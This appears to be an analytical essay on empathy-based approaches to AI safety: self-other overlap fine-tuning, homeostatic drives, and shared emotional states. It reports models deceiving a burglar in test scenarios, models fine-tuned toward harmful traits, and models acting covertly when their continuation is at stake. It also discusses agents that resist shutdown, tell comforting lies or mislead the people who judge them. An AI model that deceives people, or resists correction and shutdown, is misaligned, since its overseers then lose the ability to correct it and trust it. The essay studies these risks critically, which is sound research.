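Better prediction alone gives a model no reason to treat anyone well. Self-other overlap fine-tuning tries to change that by making a model's internal representations of itself and of others more similar. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from neuroscience. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between their responses to their own and others' distress in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain.

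Their main test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one. The model is told that it wants to steal the expensive object and keep others from stealing it. Bob wants the same object and asks which room it is in. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

For training, they wrote pairs of prompts. In one, "you" plan to steal an object and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both, and training reduces

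*L* = mean of (*A*_self − *A*_other)²

where *A*_self and *A*_other are its activations for the two prompts at the output of the attention component in one chosen layer. The training signal contains no correct answer about which room to name. The table shows the results, averaged over five training runs, along with scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general ability.

| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive when asked to be honest | Deceptive after training | MT-Bench before and after |
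|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.3, 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.8, 8.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 9.0, 8.5 |

A model that picked a room at random would be deceptive half the time, so confusion alone can't explain the fall in deception. The effect also held after changes to the burglar's name and to the wording, with average deception rates of 12%, 10% and 1%. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time.

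These tests are narrow because each involves only a single choice between two places. Carauleanu and colleagues accept that the tests may not represent complex tasks, and they propose testing the method on models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

The burglar scenario also can't distinguish honesty from projection, because Bob and the model want the same object. If the training makes the model answer Bob as it would answer itself, it will name the room with the expensive object, which is also the honest answer. The scenario could distinguish the two if Bob instead wanted the cheap object and asked where it was. An honest model would tell him, but one that confused Bob's aims with its own would send him to the expensive object.

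Training might also erase distinctions the model needs. The loss would be zero if every prompt produced the same activations, but such a model would be useless. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this with a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places. After training, Mistral and Gemma were still right every time when asked where Bob thinks the object is, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time. These results are reassuring, but the question is easy, since a model might pass by repeating the place the story connects with Bob.

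Kuhn and colleagues object that the method first has to find where a model represents itself and others. Carauleanu and colleagues disagree, and count it as an advantage that their method adjusts whole patterns of activation without much knowledge of what the patterns mean. Still, the word "you" in a story about burglars may have little to do with how a model represents itself as an assistant. They suggest instead using the labels that mark the assistant's and the user's turns in a conversation.

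They also consider whether a model might deceive itself, and so mislead people without representing anything as a lie. They reply that false beliefs would probably harm the model's performance.

The same paper reports an experiment with simulated agents that move in two dimensions. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue one. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then fine-tuned the blue agent for overlap, with an extra term that penalised departures from its original movements, to preserve its useful skills. Afterwards it behaved much like an honest agent and headed for the goal.

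In this experiment, however, the "self" activations came from moments when the red agent was out of range, and the "other" activations came from the same moments with the red agent added. An agent with high overlap therefore acts as if the red agent weren't there. This prevents it from luring the red agent into a trap, but would also prevent it from leading a partner to a charger.

This also limits the use of overlap as a way to detect deception. Overlap separated the deceptive agents from the honest ones with 94–100% accuracy, but the honest agents had no reason to react to their partner. An honest robot that changed its route to help its partner would probably have low overlap too, and be mistaken for a deceptive one.

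### Does a model use the same features for itself and others?

Carauleanu and colleagues measured overlap across the whole network as well as in the layer they trained. After training, the average squared difference between the two sets of activations fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. It did not change in Gemma, although deception had fallen by 90 points. When they then measured only Gemma's attention layers, they found a drop from 11 to 7.7. The evidence linking overlap to honesty is weaker than the deception rates suggest, because the link depends on which part of the network is measured.

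An average over thousands of activations also doesn't show whether a model has a particular feature, such as one for fear, that it uses both for itself and for others. One way to find out would be to train a probe on texts in which the model itself is under threat and apply it to texts in which Bob is under threat. If the probe still worked, the two cases would share a representation.

The separate probes for the beliefs of a protagonist and an "oracle" in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* are some evidence that the model represents the two separately. But the oracle, which stood for the "self", was an all-knowing observer of the story, which is not the model's own situation. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* found its candidate shared units in much smaller networks that controlled agents in a game.

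Emotions raise an extra difficulty because a language model learns what fear is from text about millions of people. A feature that responds to anyone's fear, including the model's own, may therefore represent only the general concept. Showing that the model shares Bob's fear would require evidence that the feature has a special role when something is at stake for the model, and it is unclear what that could be.

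### What could a language model keep intact?

Damasio thinks feelings require a body, but integrity may not require one. A language model working on a long programming task has a limited computing budget, can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and uses tools that can stop working. If the budget runs out, the model can no longer act.

A designer could turn such a shortage into a drive. Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens left for a job that needs 50,000, and the drive is the square of the shortfall in tens of thousands of tokens. The shortfall is 3, so the drive is 9. If the agent finds a method that needs only 30,000 tokens, the drive falls to 1 and the agent earns a reward of 8, before any scaling. This would be a homeostatic reward like the one for a hungry robot. The agent could also be vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense, because a model whose working text is cluttered may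 be worse at deciding what to clear out.

Needs such as having enough tokens have two weaknesses as a basis for empathy. First, a developer can restart or copy the model, so running out of tokens is no more final than the death of a simulated animal that reappears in the next episode. Second, these needs have little in common with human needs. A language model has read people's expressions of hunger and grief, but it has no hunger or grief of its own on which to train a self-decoder, and a low token count is a poor substitute.

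In *Toward Affective Empathy in AI*, Wang and Roman (2025) try to give language-processing networks an internal state they call "Artificial Pain". They fine-tuned three networks on 1,031 conversations in which people sought emotional support. The networks had to identify which of seven emotions the person felt and how intense it was, from 1 to 5, at the start and end of the conversation. Learning both tasks together raised the best network's score for identifying emotions from 0.59 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

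Its estimates of intensity were poor, correlating with people's ratings at only 0.23 for the start of the conversation and 0.27 for the end. The average squared errors were 1.43 and 1.08, whereas predicting the average rating for every person would have produced errors of 0.76 and 0.83. Wang and Roman suggest training on larger datasets.

More data could make the estimates accurate, but would not make them pain in the sense the first stage needs. They describe the user, and nothing happens to the network when they rise. In terms of drives, the network estimates *D*₂ but has no *D*₁. Man, Damasio and Neven's network for recognising digits came closer, because its errors affected its own ability to learn, but it had no partner and did not process language.

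Lim and Yalçin describe a component that could connect the two. In people, the insula is thought to turn signals from the body into good or bad feelings. An artificial version in a robot would mark signals such as a low battery or a stuck wheel as bad and pass the result on to the rest of the system. In a language model, shortages of budget, memory and working tools could all contribute to a single good-or-bad value, which would then change how the model worked, for example by making its answers shorter.

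Lim and Yalçin doubt that a fixed table of bad states and responses would amount to feeling. They think a robot would have to learn the connections between them through experience, including from people who comfort or scold it. They also ask whether anyone should build such a machine, since an agent that can suffer has a reason to remove the causes of its suffering, which may include people.

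## Would agents trained this way be safer?

The three-stage proposal is meant to produce agents that avoid harming people because they share the harm. Its critics doubt that shared states are needed to prevent manipulation, and worry that a self-preserving agent would resist being switched off. They also ask whether such an agent could suffer, and whether empathy is a good guide to conduct.

### Does mind-reading without shared stakes lead to manipulation?

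The proposal compares agents that predict feelings without sharing them to sociopaths. The best argument for this comparison is about deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wimmer and colleagues' 1983 point that an agent can plant a false belief on purpose only if it represents that belief as a step in its own plan. An agent that gets better at inferring beliefs therefore gains a means of deceiving, though this does not show that it has a motive to deceive.

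Research on antisocial people suggests that their motive has more to do with a lack of concern for others than with skill at reading them. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 318 people recruited online through Prolific. The Dark Triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Pleasure in others' suffering was the strongest predictor of these traits, with a standardised weight of 0.25. Cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others think and feel, had a weight of only 0.05 and did not help predict psychopathy.

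The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models to answer personality questionnaires as people with these traits would. Training on as few as 36 answers changed the models' behaviour on other tests. Models trained on all three traits endorsed harm in 44% of the dilemmas where it was hard to justify, up from 22%. Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' scores for dark traits. According to Crable, prosocial prompts left chatbots merely neutral, so training can do more than those prompts did.

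In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) instead strengthened three features associated with antisocial behaviour in the activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. On five-point scales, its callousness rose from 1.8 to 3.7, while its cognitive empathy fell only from 3.9 to 3.5. The model became more likely to report a colleague's error for its own advantage, but no more likely to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes. They ran only five trials per condition, and their main deception game may have been insensitive, since even telling the model to be Machiavellian did not change its answers.

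These experiments show that a model can be callous and still read emotions well, but the researchers had to make it callous. Before they intervened, the Llama model had no body and no stake in anyone's welfare, yet it gave the most caring answers the scale allowed. This is evidence against the claim that an agent without shared states will be antisocial by default, but it is weak evidence because a questionnaire measures what a model says about itself. Lulla and colleagues also speculate that safety training may suppress antisocial tendencies without removing them.

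A system can influence people without modelling their minds, which further complicates the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved people's political attitudes 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. They also raised about 15 pence more for charity than professional canvassers did from each £1 that participants could give away.

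The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across conditions the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

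The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. A speaker can also persuade without manipulating, by giving true and relevant facts. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a persuader needs to know its target's hidden states. In the paper's game, the persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. It has to reveal some facts and hold back others, depending on what the target already knows and values. In one condition the persuader can see these states, and in the other it has to ask about or infer them.

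The simplest target was a program that answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing. The other targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, states hidden | o3, states visible | People, states hidden | People, states visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
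| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the states were hidden, o3 did no better than chance against the program. It still persuaded about half of the role-playing people in that condition, although it asked them only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or valued. Successful persuasion does not by itself show that a system has modelled hidden states. The failure against the program does not prove that o3 lacks the ability, because Moore and colleagues note that it may have had trouble with planning or with such an uncooperative partner, and newer models may do better. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the game, the other models tested did about as poorly as o3's predecessor, o1-preview, when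 the states were hidden.

The results in the table also suggest that the second stage could be risky. Seeing the program's states raised o3's success rate tenfold, and an agent that could infer such states could gain the same advantage. The effect on people is less certain. The increase from 51% to 66% was not statistically significant, and the increase from 43% to 94% is based on 41 games and depends on which games the analysis excludes. Aoshima (2025) argues in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that safety tests should measure the ability to infer others' states, so that evaluators can judge whether misleading behaviour is intentional.

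The third stage would give the agent a reason not to hurt people, but not necessarily a reason to be honest with them. If the agent's drive falls whenever its partner's estimated distress falls, a comforting lie can lower the drive as effectively as real help. A companion robot might tell a patient that a worrying test result was normal. To discourage this, a designer would have to make the drive depend on the patient's health as well as their distress, or add a rule against lying.

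### Would a self-preserving agent let people switch it off?

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The argument for corrigibility is that designers make mistakes, and an agent that resists correction can make a mistake permanent. The first stage seems to work against corrigibility, because permanent shutdown is a terminal state in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense. A robot that has learned to avoid ditches might learn to avoid people who can switch it off for the same reason.

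Christov-Moore and colleagues admit in their paper on embodiment that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent may accept correction because it shares priorities with people. They also expect agents that have experienced irreversible damage to become cautious about drastic actions.

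I think the argument about caution holds for most risky actions, but not for shutdown. A permanent shutdown is irreversible for the agent, so a cautious agent has more reason to prevent it. An agent that expected to be restarted would have less to fear, but then shutdown would not be truly terminal, and the agent would be less mortal than the proposal requires. People and robots can also share the priority of surviving and still disagree about whether a particular robot should be switched off.

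How strongly an agent resists being switched off depends on its reward. Under the homeostatic reward described earlier, an agent at its set point has nothing to gain by continuing, because its drive is already zero. A hungry agent at −0.3 could still earn up to 9 points by eating, which it would lose if switched off first. An operator could wait until a robot had charged before switching it off. Waiting would not help if the designer adds a penalty for dying, or if the agent maximises empowerment, which is always zero once it is off.

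A different approach is to make the agent unsure whether its actions are good for people, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2016 as the "off-switch game". Suppose a robot thinks its planned action has a 60% chance of helping people by 10 points and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the robot lets a well-informed person stop it when the action would be harmful, the average rises to 6, so a robot that cares only about the outcome for people should not disable its off switch.

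Now suppose the robot also loses *c* points if it is switched off. Waiting for the person's decision is then worth 6 − 0.4*c*, which is less than 2 once *c* is above 10. In this example, corrigibility is compatible with only a weak drive to survive. The argument also depends on the person judging the action correctly.

Concern for others can also lead an agent to resist shutdown. A nursing robot that shares its patient's states may resist because shutdown would leave the patient without help. That would be admirable if the robot were right about the patient's needs, but the operator may be switching it off because it is wrong about them.

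Leaving out the first stage would not guarantee corrigibility. Aoshima notes that researchers have reported some current language models acting covertly or giving false answers when their continued operation is at stake. Threats are unlikely to solve this. Crable points out that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection, and that switching off a large robot or a self-driving car may require someone to reach it in time.

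### Could an agent that can be harmed also suffer?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. *Artificial consciousness* (Chella, 2023) discusses this proposal in a review of attempts to build ethical machines. The worry applies especially to the first stage, in which an agent learns by running low on energy, getting damaged and failing. If simulated agents could suffer, a researcher who ran thousands of copies could quickly cause a great deal of suffering.

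The usual reply is that a regulated variable is not a feeling. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature close to a set point, and few people think it suffers when the room is cold. Suffering also can't be just a negative reward, because a designer could then eliminate it by adding 1,000 points to every reward. In a task that never ends, this change would turn the agent's penalties into gains without affecting its best choices.

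That argument shows only that the sign of the reward doesn't settle the matter, though how the rest of the system uses the reward might. Chella describes a 2023 review in which Butlin and colleagues listed indicators from the main scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time. The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, partly because it had no senses, no body and no unified agency. An agent trained in three stages would have several of these missing features, so these conclusions are less reassuring about it than about the systems already assessed.

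Some researchers, such as Man and Damasio in their plan for machines with feelings, want machines to have something like suffering, or at least a condition that matters to them. Christov-Moore and colleagues link affect to changes in the agent's estimate of its chances of keeping its integrity. They call a threat the agent cannot resolve at once "stress", and treat it as a signal that the agent needs to update its world model or its policy. In their view, an agent for which nothing matters has no basis for caring about anyone else.

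If the agent's drive is only a number, training probably harms no one, but the agent has not experienced harm in the sense the proposal's first premise requires. An agent that does experience harm may have a firmer basis for its concern, but its designers have created a being that suffers in order to make it considerate. The simulations so far are closer to the first case. Yoshida and Man's agents fed their partners because of a term in a formula, and the results do not depend on whether the agents felt anything.

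Metzinger, and separately Agarwal and Edelman, have considered a third possibility, a machine that is conscious but does not suffer. According to Chella, they suggest that its experiences might resemble the meditative states of Buddhist tradition. Such a machine could register damage and repair it without distress. It is less clear whether it would understand distress in others, and it would not if understanding suffering requires having suffered.

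Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that even if people could build machines to which they owed moral concern, doing so would be neither necessary nor desirable. One practical reason to avoid building them is that if an agent can suffer or has an interest in continuing to exist, switching it off becomes a moral decision, and an operator might hesitate while the machine is endangering people.

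### Is empathy a good guide?

The psychologist Paul Bloom's 2016 book *Against Empathy* disputes the assumption, made in the argument so far, that more empathy would make agents behave better. Bloom compares affective empathy to a spotlight, which picks out people who are near, familiar or similar and leaves everyone else in the dark. One child with a name and a photograph can move people more than thousands who appear only in statistics. He prefers "rational compassion", concern for others guided by reasoning about what would help them most.

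Batson's experiment with Elaine fits his argument. Participants who could leave were far more willing to take her place if she seemed similar to them, even though she appeared to need help equally in both cases.

An artificial agent need not share all of these biases. If it adds up its partners' drives with equal weights, ten hungry people count ten times as much as one. However, a safeguard against overload can bring back the insensitivity to numbers. Albarracin and colleagues suggest dividing the weight among all the other agents. One partner might then have a weight of 0.5, while ten would have 0.05 each, so ten equally hungry people would together count no more than one.

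Self-simulation could also reproduce the bias towards similar partners. An agent that uses itself as a model will infer the states of partners like itself more accurately, and may overlook needs that others express differently. The partners most like a robot are other robots, so a robot might notice a copy's low battery immediately but miss an elderly person's thirst. It would then tend to help the other robot first, even if its drive weighted both partners' needs equally.

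Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a second source of the same bias. They suggest that an agent's sense of self might expand to include reliable partners, much as social animals quickly identify with those that mimic or synchronise with them. But people who need care are often the hardest to coordinate with. Eldercare is one of the paper's intended uses, and a person with dementia may act unpredictably and be unable to return help.

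A designer could reduce these biases by training the agent with many kinds of partner, checking its estimates separately for each group, and fixing equal weights for the groups. The agent's fairness would then come from the designer's principles rather than from its empathy, which is close to what Bloom recommends. Defenders of the proposal could reply that reasoning about what helps people most is useless unless the agent wants to help them. They could argue that coupling makes the agent care about people, and that a principle of fairness can then guide how it distributes that concern.

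### Rules, preferences and shared states

The main alternatives to shared states are explicit rules and learned human preferences. Ronald Arkin proposed a rule-based system for military robots, in which the robot checks each action against rules such as the Geneva Convention before taking it. People can read and debate these rules before the robot acts. Chella objects that even rules everyone accepts can be hard for a machine to interpret in practice, as happens in many of Isaac Asimov's robot stories.

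A robot can apply a rule more flexibly if it can predict consequences. Chella describes a design by Alan Winfield in which a robot simulates itself and its surroundings. If it sees a person walking towards a ditch, it can work out how to step in between. The robot needs a model of the person and an instruction to prevent harm, but it does not need to have been harmed itself. The design is a counterexample to the claim that a robot must be vulnerable to protect people, at least when the danger is easy to predict.

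Systems that learn preferences don't need a complete list of rules. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the system to produce answers with high scores. The reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, and its scores can reflect honesty, fairness and accepting correction as well as kindness.

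The weakness of this method is that it rewards what people approve of, and people can be fooled. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the proportion of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. If people like these supplied the comparisons, a system could score highly by telling convincing falsehoods.

| Source of good conduct | What it needs from people | How it can fail |
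|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Someone to anticipate and describe the harm | The rule is missing, or the system misinterprets it |
| Learned preferences | Judgments that identify good answers | The system learns to please or mislead the judges |
| Shared states | A choice of drives and of how much each partner counts | The agent misreads a partner, or protects itself instead |

Shared states have one clear advantage over the alternatives, because an agent that can recognise distress may respond to a harm that no rule mentions and no judge has considered. But coupling is not obviously harder to remove than learned preferences. Lulla and colleagues changed their models with a few dozen examples, and anyone with access to a coupled agent's objective could set *w* to zero.

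Designers can also combine the methods. Rules could forbid comforting lies and require the agent to accept shutdown, while people's judgments could help decide how much weight the agent gives different partners. The agent's response to others' distress would then be one safeguard among several.

Researchers could find out what shared states add by testing all three approaches on a danger that affects people but not robots, such as an odourless gas. A robot with explicit rules would act if its rules covered gas leaks. One trained on preferences would have to generalise from judgments about other dangers. A robot trained in three stages would have no experience of being poisoned, so it would have to recognise that the people around it were becoming unwell, and by then it might be too late to help.
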